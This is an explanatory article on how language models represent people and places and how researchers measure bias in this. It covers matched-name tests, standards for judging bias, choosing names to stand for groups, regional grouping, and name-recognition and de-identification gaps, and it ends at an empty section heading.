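# How language models represent people, places and regions, and how bias in this is measured

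## What it means for a language model to be biased about a person or place

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It can also answer questions, summarise reports and sort documents into categories. Much of its training text is about particular people, countries and organisations, so it also learns associations with their names. Researchers who study this kind of bias ask whether a model's descriptions, judgements or knowledge differ between people or places, and whether anything in the task justifies the difference.

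A language model could be given a news item saying that Sweden circulated an ambitious policy roadmap, but that its funding claims collapsed once partners asked to verify them. The model has to label Sweden's action as credible or not credible, and then do the same for an item that is identical except that Algeria replaces Sweden. The right label is "not credible" both times because the funding claims failed in both items. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) put different countries into sentences like this in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, and the judgements of the sixteen models they tested changed with the country's name. These changes are evidence about the models, not about how credible Sweden or Algeria is.

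A *template* is a sentence with a blank for a name, and a *matched pair* is two inputs that differ only in the name or group label. A *named entity* is a particular person, place or organisation that a text refers to by name. *Entity bias* is a change in a model's output caused only by swapping one such name for another. *Geographic bias* is broader and covers any systematic difference in how a model describes or evaluates places or their residents, or in how much information it has about them.

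A model can shift its judgement without changing its answer. It reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt ends with "Label:" and allows only two answers (a *forced choice*), a researcher can measure the probability of each answer as well as which one wins. Suppose two prompts differ only in the country they name, and "not credible" gets a probability of 0.90 for Algeria and 0.80 for Sweden (these numbers are invented). The printed label is the same. But if "credible" counts 2 points and "not credible" 1, as in the scoring that Elbouanani and colleagues use, the expected score is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.10 for Algeria and 1.20 for Sweden. Such a gap can do harm where the evidence in the text is weak enough for a small shift to change the answer, or where another program uses the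 score and ignores the label.

The probabilities also depend on the stage of training. Developers first produce a *base model*, which learns only to predict text and continues whatever it receives. They then train it further to follow instructions and meet human preferences, which produces an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind most people know as a chatbot. Comparing the two versions shows roughly how the later training changed a bias. The comparison is rough because it captures only the combined effect of many choices, such as who rated the answers and what guidelines they followed.

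### Two senses of "represent"

In the ordinary sense, a model represents Algeria through the tone and judgments in what it writes about the country, and through whether it mentions the country at all. Engineers also use "represent" for what happens inside the model. Text passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new lists of numbers, called the model's *activations*. What the model has learned about Algeria can affect the next word only if it shows up somewhere in these activations.

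A language model can encode a fact about a place without portraying the place in a biased way. To answer questions about national income, for example, a model must somehow encode that Norway is richer than Mali, and removing that information would only make it less informed. The information becomes a problem when it influences a judgement to which it is irrelevant.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activations of seven small open models. The researchers showed each model the same fairness question twice, changing only an inserted label that indicated whether the two groups in the question warranted equal or different treatment. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to find the individual units, or *neurons*, that changed most with the label, then switched off a hundred of these in every layer. The models'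 scores fell by about 35% on average on questions where equal treatment was right, and by about 17% where different treatment was right. Switching off the same number of neurons at random had much less effect. Finding neurons that vary with a label shows that the information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as switching them off. A *probe*, a simple model that learns to predict a property such as latitude from another model's activations, also shows only that the information is present. *Steering*, another intervention, adds a chosen direction to the activations to see whether the output changes.

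### Four standards

Calling any of this bias requires a standard for what the model should have done. The funding-claim test uses *invariance*, which means that the output should not change when the name does. This is the easiest standard to apply because it needs no outside data and a computer can swap millions of names. But it only makes sense when the rest of the text determines the answer. The answer to a question about a country's capital, for example, should change with the country.

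One standard for judging bias is *factual accuracy*, or how closely a model's answers match the facts. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) define geographic bias as systematic error in predictions about places. They give a model coordinates and nearby landmarks, ask it to rate a property such as population density from 0.0 to 9.9, and compare the ratings with real data to see which regions it overrates. They also ask about the attractiveness and morality of residents, for which no data exist, so they need a second definition of bias. Under this one, the ideal model gives every place the same rating, gives random ratings, or refuses to answer.

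A different worry is that some places hardly appear. Here the standard is an *expected share*, and someone has to choose it. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, chose each country's share of the world's English speakers. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. (Part of such a gap can be mechanical. To get the probability of a name, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, and a name that the model splits up, as in "U", "g", "anda", tends to come out lower.)

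In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions such as when the tax year ends, without naming a country. In languages other than English, 50% of responses gave the American answer, compared with the 26% expected from the overlap between countries' true answers. Among countries that share a language, they expect each to appear about equally often, so they count it as bias when populous countries crowd out small ones. Some of that imbalance would be correct if the expected shares were based on population instead, and there is no neutral share to use as a default.

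The remaining standard is *equal accuracy*, which requires the model to be right as often for one group as for another. A model that is right 60% of the time for every group meets this standard but is still a poor model. Elbouanani and colleagues found lower accuracy on sentences about countries in the poorest quarter by GDP. Small gaps of this kind can be noise. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports exam accuracy for Claude 3.5 Haiku when the prompt includes a persona. In philosophy, the model scored 71% with a female persona and 77% with a male one, but on a test of moral scenarios it scored 49% with the female persona and 45% with the male one. Because the direction of the gap changes between subjects, these differences are weak evidence of bias against either gender.

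These standards can conflict. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them reward treating groups alike. In late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular tests of this type, but they seldom got above 0.75 on questions the researchers wrote in which groups sometimes do differ. In one question, the model has to choose whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the higher percentage of Christians in 2010, or whether the two were "roughly equal". A model that picks "roughly equal" for every pair of countries never favours either one, so it passes on invariance, but it is wrong whenever the two countries differ. Prompts that told a model to avoid bias generally made this worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an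 occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

Newer models still misjudge when groups should be treated differently. Zhang and colleagues first asked each model whether a scenario called for different treatment, which was true of exactly half the scenarios in each set. GPT-5.6 Luna answered yes for 97% of scenarios about affirmative action and 11% of those about cultural appropriation. The researchers argue that models can identify relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. In line with this, splitting the question into two steps gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The scenarios raise questions of value, however, so the "correct" answers reflect the test-makers' own views about who deserves what. The conflict between factuality and fairness is clearer for questions of fact, where *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*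 (2025) shows mathematically that the two, as its metrics define them, trade off against each other.

### What harm, and to whom

Failing a standard does not by itself hurt anyone. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) built an influential critique on this point in *Language (Technology) is Power*. They read 146 papers on "bias" in language technology, all they could find up to May 2020, and compared each paper's reasons for concern with what it measured. They distinguished two kinds of harm. *Allocational harm* occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, as when a hiring tool ranks applicants lower because of their names. *Representational harm* occurs when a system shows a group in a worse light, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists, even if nobody loses a job or a loan as a result.

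Thirty of the papers, or 21%, gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many papers measured stereotypes without examining allocational harms such as lost jobs. Another 23 papers gave a vague reason for concern or none.

Blodgett and colleagues start from the observation that calling a behaviour biased means calling it bad. Every measurement of bias therefore depends on a value judgement, and when researchers leave that judgement unstated, they can use the same name for quite different problems. "Racial bias", for example, had come to cover both sentiment scores that shift with African American names and toxicity filters that rate African American English as more offensive. The sentiment scores concern the people a text is about, while the filters affect the people who wrote it, who may see their posts disappear or have to change how they write.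 Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also insist that representational harm matters in its own right, not only as a possible cause of lost jobs, because language helps to maintain social hierarchies.

For the Swedish and Algerian news items, the harm depends on who uses the label and for what. If a lender uses it to screen countries, Algerians may lose money. If it influences a news summary, it damages a reputation. In a laboratory, a wrong label harms no one. Elbouanani and colleagues accept that the harm depends on use and present their scores as signals of a model's tendencies, which seems the right reading. The demand to identify the harm is hard to meet for a general-purpose model, because it has too many uses for anyone to list the harms in advance. Swapping names can also reveal a fault before anyone knows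 what harm it will cause.

Later work has tried to make the vocabulary more precise. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosophy of language, which distinguishes an act, such as asking for the salt, from its effects, such as being passed the salt. The paper similarly separates what a system does (stereotype, demean or erase) from what follows in the world. Corvi and colleagues argue that the harm occurs when the output appears, because the output further reinforces a harmful social hierarchy at that moment, even if some effects on people's beliefs come later. Testing outputs can identify the behaviour but cannot confirm that it reinforces the hierarchy, a claim that rests on theory. There is also disagreement about how to classify harms. The 2020 survey counts a system working worse for some groups as a representational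 harm, while Corvi and colleagues list quality of service as a separate kind.

Omission is harder to identify than insult because the output contains no offending text. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that showing erasure requires describing a better alternative. A summary that leaves out people's nationalities, for example, has erased nothing if the original documents never gave them. A researcher therefore has to specify who or what is missing, where to look for it, and what information the output should reflect. The researcher must also describe the better output, explain how the actual one plays down its subject by comparison, and name the social or historical pattern that makes this objectionable. The Pakistan example meets these requirements fairly well. It specifies the country, uses next-word probabilities as evidence, and gives the count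 of English speakers as the alternative, which readers can dispute because it is stated openly.

### Correlation and effect size

A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 to 1 (both rise together). Pearson's correlation, the common version, measures how well a straight line fits the relation. Spearman's first replaces each number with its rank. Manvi and colleagues prefer ranks because a model's rating of 8.3 has no fixed meaning, while the order in which it rates places does. Models' ratings of average temperature reached a rank correlation of 0.89 with the real figures. A correlation can be high even when the ratings barely differ. A model that rated rich places 5.1 and poor ones 5.0 would still have a strong rank correlation with wealth, so Manvi and colleagues multiply the correlation by a measure of how widely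 the ratings spread.

To compare two groups, researchers often report an *effect size*, usually Cohen's d:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / s

where s is the spread within the groups. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible, 0.2 to 0.5 small, 0.5 to 0.8 medium, and anything from 0.8 up large. This answers a different question from a significance test, whose p-value indicates how surprising a gap would be if chance alone were at work. With enough data, almost any gap is significant. In the tests by Elbouanani and colleagues, bias averaged 0.088 when models chose between numbered labels and 0.076 when they chose between words. The p-value was below 0.01, yet d was only 0.14. The reverse trap exists too: if the members of each group barely differ among themselves, s is tiny, and a gap of no practical importance can produce a large d.

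## How names are chosen to stand for groups, and how the world is divided into regions

Anyone testing how a language model treats a group of people must first put that group into words. They can state the group, as in "the Iraqi family", or use a name that suggests it, as in "Hussein's family". The label is clearer, but the name is closer to what appears in real applications and letters. A name also suggests several things at once, which is a drawback. Testers face a similar decision with places, since a "place" can be a point on a map, a city or half the world.

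### Where the names come from

Testing with names is older than language models. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that American employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than applicants with matching résumés and Black-sounding names. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names that were far more common in one racial group than the other. Researchers still use the list. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models decide about job applicants, borrowers and patients, and at least twelve of its thirty names have first names from that line of research.

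Census data cover far more people. The tables from the 2020 census include first names by race and sex for the first time since 1990, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026). The Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* covers 53,615 first names and 156,621 surnames, each shared by at least 100 people.

Before this release, researchers had to get data on first names from other sources. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) used mortgage applications, partly because birth records leave out people born abroad, about 13% of the US population. Mortgage applications, however, leave out people who never try to buy a home. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) used voter files from six Southern states where voters report their own race.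 Its lists are larger, with 136,000 first names and 338,000 surnames, but they heavily under-represent Hispanic and Asian Americans.

Tables like these give two easily confused quantities, the share of people with a name who belong to a group and the share of the group who have that name. In the 2020 census, 91% of people named Garcia were Hispanic, so the name is a strong signal that someone is Hispanic. Yet the ten most common surnames among Hispanic Americans together cover only 14.2% of them. Researchers usually choose names by the first quantity because they want a clear signal. A test of "Black names" therefore tests the most distinctive ones, and its result may not apply to a Black American with a less distinctive name, such as Michael Johnson.

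Records also show only who bears a name, so researchers use surveys to find out what readers infer from it. For *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked 4,026 US residents to judge 600 full names. Respondents did not fully agree on even the clearest names: 93% took Thomas Wagner for White, 91% took Wei Li for Asian and 89% took Lakisha Jackson for Black. People recognised names from their own racial group 85% of the time and names from other groups 71% of the time. For *Different names, different discrimination?*, 990 people in Flanders rated 180 Belgian, Moroccan, Polish, Turkish and Congolese names for origin, religiosity and social class, although all the raters belonged to the ethnic majority.

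It is debatable how much human ratings of names matter, since a model's output depends on the group the model associates with a name. On that reasoning, *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests how models assess start-up founders, used GPT-4o to generate all 36 founders' names. It did not check the names with human raters or prediction tools.

A model may also underrepresent some groups when it invents names. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four models to name people in various occupations in India. Surnames linked to the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, historically disadvantaged communities with special legal protection, made up 8% to 11% of the names, depending on the model. These communities are about 29% of the population, though part of the gap may arise because many members have surnames that do not reveal caste.

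### Which groups researchers test

Much of the work concerns race and gender in the US, where the data are best. In a typical design, Morla and colleagues cross three racial groups (White, Black and Hispanic) with two genders and use five names for each combination. Roy and colleagues add Asian and South Asian names, for a total of 400 first names.

Groupings that cover the whole world tend to be rougher. Berlincioni, Cultrera and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt and Prejudice*, sorted more than 300 names into African, African-American, Anglo, Arab, Asian, European and Hispanic, which they describe as a compromise between accuracy and practicality. The "African" label covers everyone from Morocco's southern neighbours to South Africa. To study caste, researchers rely on surnames. Roy and colleagues took surnames from India's 2011 caste census and compared those linked to the Scheduled Castes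 and Tribes with those outside these categories.

Some groups hardly appear in name tests. *Auditing a Moving Target* is unusual in including Kurds and Roma. Native Americans are hard to include because the voter data merge them into a category called "Other". For that category, the link between surname and group has a correlation of only 0.16 with the census, compared with 0.95 or more for every other group. The Commercial Dispatch's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the US* lists John, Hunt and Jacobs among the leading surnames of American Indian and Alaska Native residents, but few readers would connect these names with the group. Name tests also tend to assume two genders, and a name does not give a person's age. Morla and colleagues left age out because they would have had to write it into the profile, which is a different kind of test.

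### What else a name suggests

Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the study's thirty names with no other information. Every rating matched the intended race. The volunteers also judged the Black names to be of lower social status in 56% of ratings, but never the White names. They assumed that people with the Hispanic names were born abroad 95% of the time. Ten volunteers is a small sample, but larger surveys by Crabtree and colleagues found a similar pattern, with respondents expecting people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and income. If a model scores Lakisha below Emily, it may be responding to race, assumed poverty or both.

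First names also go in and out of fashion, so a name is a clue to a person's age. The Census Bureau found little overlap between the most popular names for babies born in 2020 and those in the whole population that year. A researcher who picks from a recent baby-name list is therefore picking children's names. Ming, Shi and Hu (2026), in *NameBERT*, compared the names of US-based academic authors with baby records from 1954 to 1999. George was slightly more common among the academics than in the records, while Brittany was about an eighth as common, mainly because people called Brittany are younger.

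Rare names complicate these tests because the program that cuts text into tokens tends to keep common names whole and split rare ones. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) studied the influence of token length separately from that of race and gender in three early models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). If the Black names in a test mostly split into three tokens and the White names stay whole, an apparent racial gap could be partly due to differences in how common the names are.

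Researchers deal with this in several ways. They can match names across groups on frequency, token count, and perceived income and education. Crabtree and colleagues published their ratings of the last two for this purpose. Researchers can also hold part of the name fixed, as Morla and colleagues do when they pair Emily Walsh with Greg Walsh, so that only the first name signals gender. Or they can drop names that may be skewing the result and check whether it holds. In the hiring part of Morla and colleagues' study, White men's names scored slightly lower than the rest and were also among the harder ones to pronounce. When the researchers removed everyone called Schroeder, including the hardest name of all, White men's names still scored lower in three of the four cases where the gap had appeared.

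Using many names matters more than repeating the same prompt. The founder test behind *Auditing a Moving Target* makes 5,400 calls per model but uses only three names for each combination of origin and gender. Running every prompt 25 times shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, but not how the model would treat other names for the same group.

A tougher check is to signal the group another way, such as through dialect or an explicit statement. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) did this and compared the direction of the gap that each cue produced. The direction for a single cue differed from the majority in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. This is a serious problem for any study that draws general conclusions about a group from names alone.

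Matching is not always the right choice, though. Crabtree and colleagues point out that assumptions about class may be part of how racial discrimination works. A bank's model that denies Lakisha a loan because it associates her name with poverty still harms her. Matched names suit a study of what causes a gap, but unmatched names are better for measuring how people with those names are treated.

### Removing the label does not remove the group

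Deleting race or nationality from a text can prevent bias only if the model cannot work out the group from what is left. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave six models the names and counties of American voters and asked for each voter's race, which he could check against the voters' own reports.

His point of comparison was Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard statistical method in the US. It combines what a surname suggests with what an address suggests:

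P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that a neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. The odds that a resident with that surname is Black rather than White are then 4 to 1, so BISG gives an 80% probability that the resident is Black. The method usually ignores first names, and it tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly White areas.

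The paper's abstract compares an accuracy of up to 84.7% for language models with 68.2% for BISG, but these figures come from different samples. The 84.7% comes from 300 Florida voters, on whom BISG reached 79.8%. The fairer comparison uses 10,000 Florida voters, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. On this sample, Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.8% and BISG 68.2%. Equal numbers put BISG at a disadvantage, since it does well on White voters, who are the majority in the real electorate. Gemini identified 82% of Black voters and BISG 49%. Without the county, Gemini's accuracy fell by only one percentage point, so nearly all the information was in the name.

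Accuracy varied much more elsewhere. Gemini correctly identified the sect of 64.3% of voters from seven Lebanese religious sects, ranging from 97% for Armenian Orthodox voters to 12% for Roman Catholics. It identified 97% of people from the Scheduled Castes in land records from the Indian state of Bihar, where many surnames reveal caste, but 48% among village leaders in Rajasthan. This variation makes the caste test by Roy and colleagues harder to interpret. They found no significant difference in résumé scores between their two sets of surnames, but this may be because the models treated the castes alike or because some of the surnames didn't indicate caste clearly enough.

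An employer who deletes the "race" field but keeps the names has not hidden race from the model. Deleting the names may not be enough either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which nine open models could still infer applicants' demographics from the prose of anonymised résumés. But a model that can infer demographics does not necessarily use them in its decisions, just as it may not use information that a probe finds inside it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model that links a surname to elite universities does not necessarily favour that surname in a later decision.

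Finding out requires removing the labels and measuring the bias again, and Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, did this for nationality. They started from BBQ, a 2021 set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, and replaced 68 nationalities with typical first names, ten for each. In one question, an estate agent is selling an Indian family's home and an Iraqi family's home, and the model has to say which is hard to sell because it smells. In the new version the homes belong to Santhosh's family and Hussein's family. Nothing in the text settles the matter, so the right answer is "unknown". The score for such questions is:

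bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × s − 1)

where s is the share of stereotyped answers among those that pick one of the two families. A model that always answers "unknown" gets 0, and one that always picks the stereotyped family gets 1.

The score fell for all six models when names replaced labels. GPT-4o's fell from 0.035 to 0.006 and Claude Haiku's from 0.290 to 0.091. Haiku's accuracy rose only slightly, from 38% to 41%. It still guessed almost as often, but the stereotyped share of its guesses dropped from about 73% to 58%.

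Bias may have dropped because names call up weaker stereotypes than labels do, or because the models often failed to connect the name with the nationality. The second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the drop. Many first names are used in several countries, as Pelosio and colleagues acknowledge with the example of Mohammed, now one of the most common names for newborns in the UK. When Ming and colleagues gave GPT-5, a later model, 99 countries to choose from, it named the right country for only 58.6% of full names. The bias that remains in the name version is therefore better evidence than the drop, because it shows that some stereotyping occurs even when the signal of nationality is weak. All six models have since been replaced by newer ones.

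### Drawing boundaries around places

Ming and colleagues also merged their 99 countries into larger groups and scored GPT-5 again. Its accuracy rose to 75.3% with 39 groups and 79.1% with 12. It rose because many confusions between neighbouring countries, such as Russia and Ukraine, no longer counted as errors, not because the model had become better at reading names. Results about places also depend on how the places are grouped, which geographers call the *modifiable areal unit problem*.

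The smallest unit is a coordinate, which Manvi and colleagues used. Coordinates avoid borders, but researchers still have to choose where to put the points. An even grid puts many of them in deserts and forests, while sampling by population puts many in India and China. Neighbourhoods and cities are closer to how people think of places, and a test in which ChatGPT picks the better of two places needs units with names. States and provinces can reveal differences within a country, as the caste results from Bihar and Rajasthan do. Countries are convenient because most official statistics are reported by country, but they can contain very different populations. *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* treats the Democratic Republic of Congo as one origin while noting that its ethnic groups differ in religion and language. Dividing the world by country can also split a single group. Kurds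 live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, so a table of countries includes them in four national averages but gives no separate figure for them.

Grouping countries involves further choices. Elbouanani and colleagues compared countries by GDP quartile, but India ranks near the top by total GDP and in the lower half by GDP per person, so its quartile depends on which measure is used. The term "Global South" is even looser. It usually covers most of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and a finding about it can change depending on whether the researcher includes China or the Gulf states.

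Regional averages can hide a model's poor results for one country, and they can change depending on how countries are grouped. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about each of eight countries. It gets 90%, 88%, 86% and 40% right for the four countries in region A, and 77%, 76%, 76% and 75% for the four in region B. Both regions average 76%, so a regional table shows no gap, although the model gets most of the questions about one country wrong. If that country lies on the border between the regions and another researcher assigns it to region B, the same answers give averages of 88% for region A and 68.8% for region B, a gap of about 19 points.

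Weighting by population does not solve the problem. If the four countries in the original region A have 60, 20, 10 and 10 million people respectively, the weighted average is 84.2%, and the badly served country is even harder to see. Averaging also tends to strengthen correlations, because differences within each group cancel out. A link between wealth and accuracy can look almost perfect across four income groups but much weaker across 190 countries.

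Grouping countries is still useful because averaging over more questions reduces noise. With 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 76% can easily score 70% or 82% by chance, so ranking countries that differ by a few points means little. A score of 40% would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A study can therefore report regional averages for precision, but it should also give the result for each country and check whether the gap between regions remains when the countries are grouped differently.

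## Recognising the names of people and places in text

*Named entity recognition* (NER) is the task of finding every name in a text and labelling it as a person, a place or an organisation. Software needs it to remove patients' names from medical records or map the villages in a flood report, and it was a routine step in text processing long before chatbots existed. Bias is relatively easy to look for in NER because the right answer is seldom in dispute. In "Charlotte is eating food", for example, Charlotte is a person. A system that correctly labels men's names as people more often than women's names fails the standard of equal accuracy.

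### How a system labels names and how researchers score it

Given the sentence "Charlotte and Omar Haddad drove from Springfield to meet Priya at Oxfam", a typical named entity recognition (NER) system splits it into tokens and computes the probability of each label for each token. The labels include "start of a person's name", "continuation of a person's name", the equivalents for places and organisations, and "not part of a name". The system then picks the most probable sequence of labels and joins the pieces of each name, so that "Omar" and "Haddad" are treated as one person. It uses both the word itself, including the capital letter, and the context, since something that people drive from is probably a place. Older systems learned these patterns from texts in which people had labelled every name by hand. A chatbot can do the same job from a written instruction, such as to list everyone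 a text mentions.

The sentence has five named entities: three people, a place and an organisation. Suppose a system returns four. It labels Omar Haddad as a person, Springfield as a place and Oxfam as an organisation, all correctly, but it also labels Charlotte as a place, and it overlooks Priya. *Precision* is the share of the returned entities that are right, *recall* is the share of the real entities that the system found and labelled correctly, and *F1* combines the two:

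precision = 3 / 4 = 0.75

recall = 3 / 5 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

F1 is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a system can't get a good score by labelling everything. For people alone, the system returned one name, which was correct, so its precision is 1.0, but its recall is only 1/3. Studies of bias mostly compare recall between groups, because recall measures the share of people in the text that the system finds. Scores also depend on how strict the matching is. If the system had returned "Omar" without "Haddad", exact matching would count this as an error, but partial matching would count it as correct.

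A system can fail on a person's name in two ways. It can give the name the wrong type, as it did with Charlotte, or miss it, as it did with Priya. A program that uses the results to count the people in the news would leave out both women. A program that blanks out names of every type would hide Charlotte's name but leave Priya's visible.

### Women tagged as places

Charlotte was the eighth most popular name for girls born in the US in 2018, and the leading NER systems of the time almost always labelled it as a place. Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, found this by taking 139 years of US baby names, from 1880 to 2018, and putting them into nine templates such as "[name] is going to school". They ran the sentences through five systems: Flair, CoreNLP, and the small, medium and large versions of spaCy. For each year they computed an error rate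 for girls and another for boys:

error = (babies whose name the system did not label as a person) / (all babies in that year's records)

They also computed a version of the error rate in which each name counts once, however many babies have it, and they counted missed names separately from names given the wrong type. They report full results for the template "[name] is a person", which almost tells the system that the name belongs to a person. Even with this template, the error rate weighted by number of babies was higher for girls in every system and for both kinds of error. When each name counted once, the girls' rate was higher in all but four marginal cases.

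Flair's five most common errors on girls' names in 2018 were Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora, all of which it tagged as places. Together these names belonged to 39,471 babies. The five most common errors on boys' names (Christian, Jordan, Roman, Kaiden and King) belonged to 20,930 babies. Some of the gap between girls and boys therefore comes from American naming habits, since Madison is a city as well as a girl's name. But the rest of the sentence shows whether the word means a person or a place, and Flair relied too heavily on the word itself.

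Software updates did not reliably reduce errors. Version 3.9 of CoreNLP missed fewer names than version 3.8 but gave more of them the wrong type, so the total error stayed the same. For example, version 3.8 gave the name June no label, while version 3.9 labelled it as a date. An update to the medium spaCy model raised the error rate, and the average increase was twice as large for women's names as for men's.

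Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, sorted 123 first names into eight groups by gender and race, treating Muslim names as a group alongside Black, Hispanic and White ones. They used the names to generate 217 million sentences such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash." They also included an invented name, Syedtiastephen, to test how well each system did from context and capital letters alone. The table shows the share of names that four of their six systems labelled as people.

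| Names | spaCy small | spaCy large | CoreNLP | ELMo-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Black men | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Hispanic women | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Hispanic men | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Muslim women | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Muslim men | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| White women | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
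| Invented name | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

White names did best in every system except the one based on ELMo, a 2018 language model that builds each word from its letters and reads it in context. The gender gap is less consistent. It is 21 points among White names in the small spaCy model, but in the large one it mostly disappears or favours women. These results show how much the gender gap depends on the list of names, more than they contradict Mehrabi and colleagues. The White women in this test have names like Emily and Betsy, which are not place names. Victoria and Santiago, which are, appear on the Hispanic lists, and Santiago was among the three names that the ELMo-based system got wrong most often, usually by tagging it as a place.

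One of the remaining systems used word representations that their developers had already adjusted to reduce gender and ethnic stereotypes. It still recognised 70% of Black women's names and 96% of White men's. Removing unpleasant associations from "Lakisha" does not help a system recognise it as a name. When Mishra and colleagues put all the text in lower case, spaCy and CoreNLP recognised hardly any names, so the differences between groups disappeared from their results.

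Both teams looked for an explanation in the training data. CoNLL-2003, a standard training set for NER, consists of Reuters news stories from 1996. Girls' names make up 62% of the distinct names in the US baby records, but Mehrabi and colleagues found that they make up only 42% of the names from those records that appear in the CoNLL-2003 training text. The figure for OntoNotes, another common training set, was also 42%. Mishra and colleagues found that CoNLL-2003 also had far more White names than others. The skew is consistent with the errors but does not prove that it caused them. Changing the training data and testing again would give better evidence, and researchers working on medical records have done this.

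### Hiding names in medical records

Hospitals share patients' notes for research, and US privacy rules let them do so if they first mask 18 kinds of identifier, including names. If the masking software misses a name, whoever receives the file can see who has the diagnosis. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a miss breaks the rules and exposes the patient to identity theft. Missing a name usually does more damage than wrongly masking an ordinary word, and it can't be undone once the file is shared.

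Small differences in recall also add up, because a patient's name usually appears more than once in a record. If a name appears five times, software that catches each mention with a probability of 0.99 removes all five in 95% of records. At a probability of 0.95, it removes all five in only 77%. This assumes that misses are independent, but a system that misses a name because it is unfamiliar will probably miss it again, so the same people's names will be leaked repeatedly.

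Xiao and colleagues put 16 sets of names into 100 templates based on real hospital discharge notes and tested nine tools, including commercial services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Gender made little difference to the results. Amazon's service, for example, scored 0.005 for gender on their measure of disparity, 0.022 for race and 0.032 for how common a name was. On average, the tools recognised rare White names better than more common Asian ones. They were also more likely to miss names that are ordinary English words, whatever race the names were associated with. Xiao and colleagues then trained two of the open tools further on clinical text with a wider range of names, and the gaps by race and popularity narrowed.

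Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, repeated the exercise with language models. They trained small models on 1,000 hospital discharge summaries that contained American names, addresses and phone numbers, then swapped in details from other countries to test them. BERT, a small model from 2018, found every British name but only 58% to 60% of Hindi names and 52% to 53% of Bengali ones. ClinicalBERT, a version of the same size with extra training on medical notes, found at least 94% of the Bengali names.

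The differences between women's and men's names were mostly below 0.05, much smaller than the gap between British and Bengali names. But in the six smaller Llama and Qwen models, recall was higher for men's names in all thirty comparisons outside Mandarin, by one to six points. Chance would rarely produce such a consistent pattern, so Zambare and colleagues' conclusion that there is no gender disparity is slightly too strong.

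The much larger Llama-70B, which worked from instructions and an example, found 98% or 99% of names whatever their origin. It did this partly by masking too much, and 38% of what it masked in the notes with Hindi identifiers was not an identifier. It was also about two hundred times slower than BERT. A remedy that takes less computing is to train the small models on identifiers from several countries. This raised BERT's recall for all types of Bengali identifier from 0.75 to 0.998, and recall was still 0.995 when the training data included every variety except Bengali. Training on several naming traditions apparently stopped the model from relying on names being American, which helped even with a tradition it was not trained on. The replacement names came from a software library with fairly short lists for some languages, so the identifiers of real Bengali patients may be harder to find than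 those in this test.

### Names one letter away from something else

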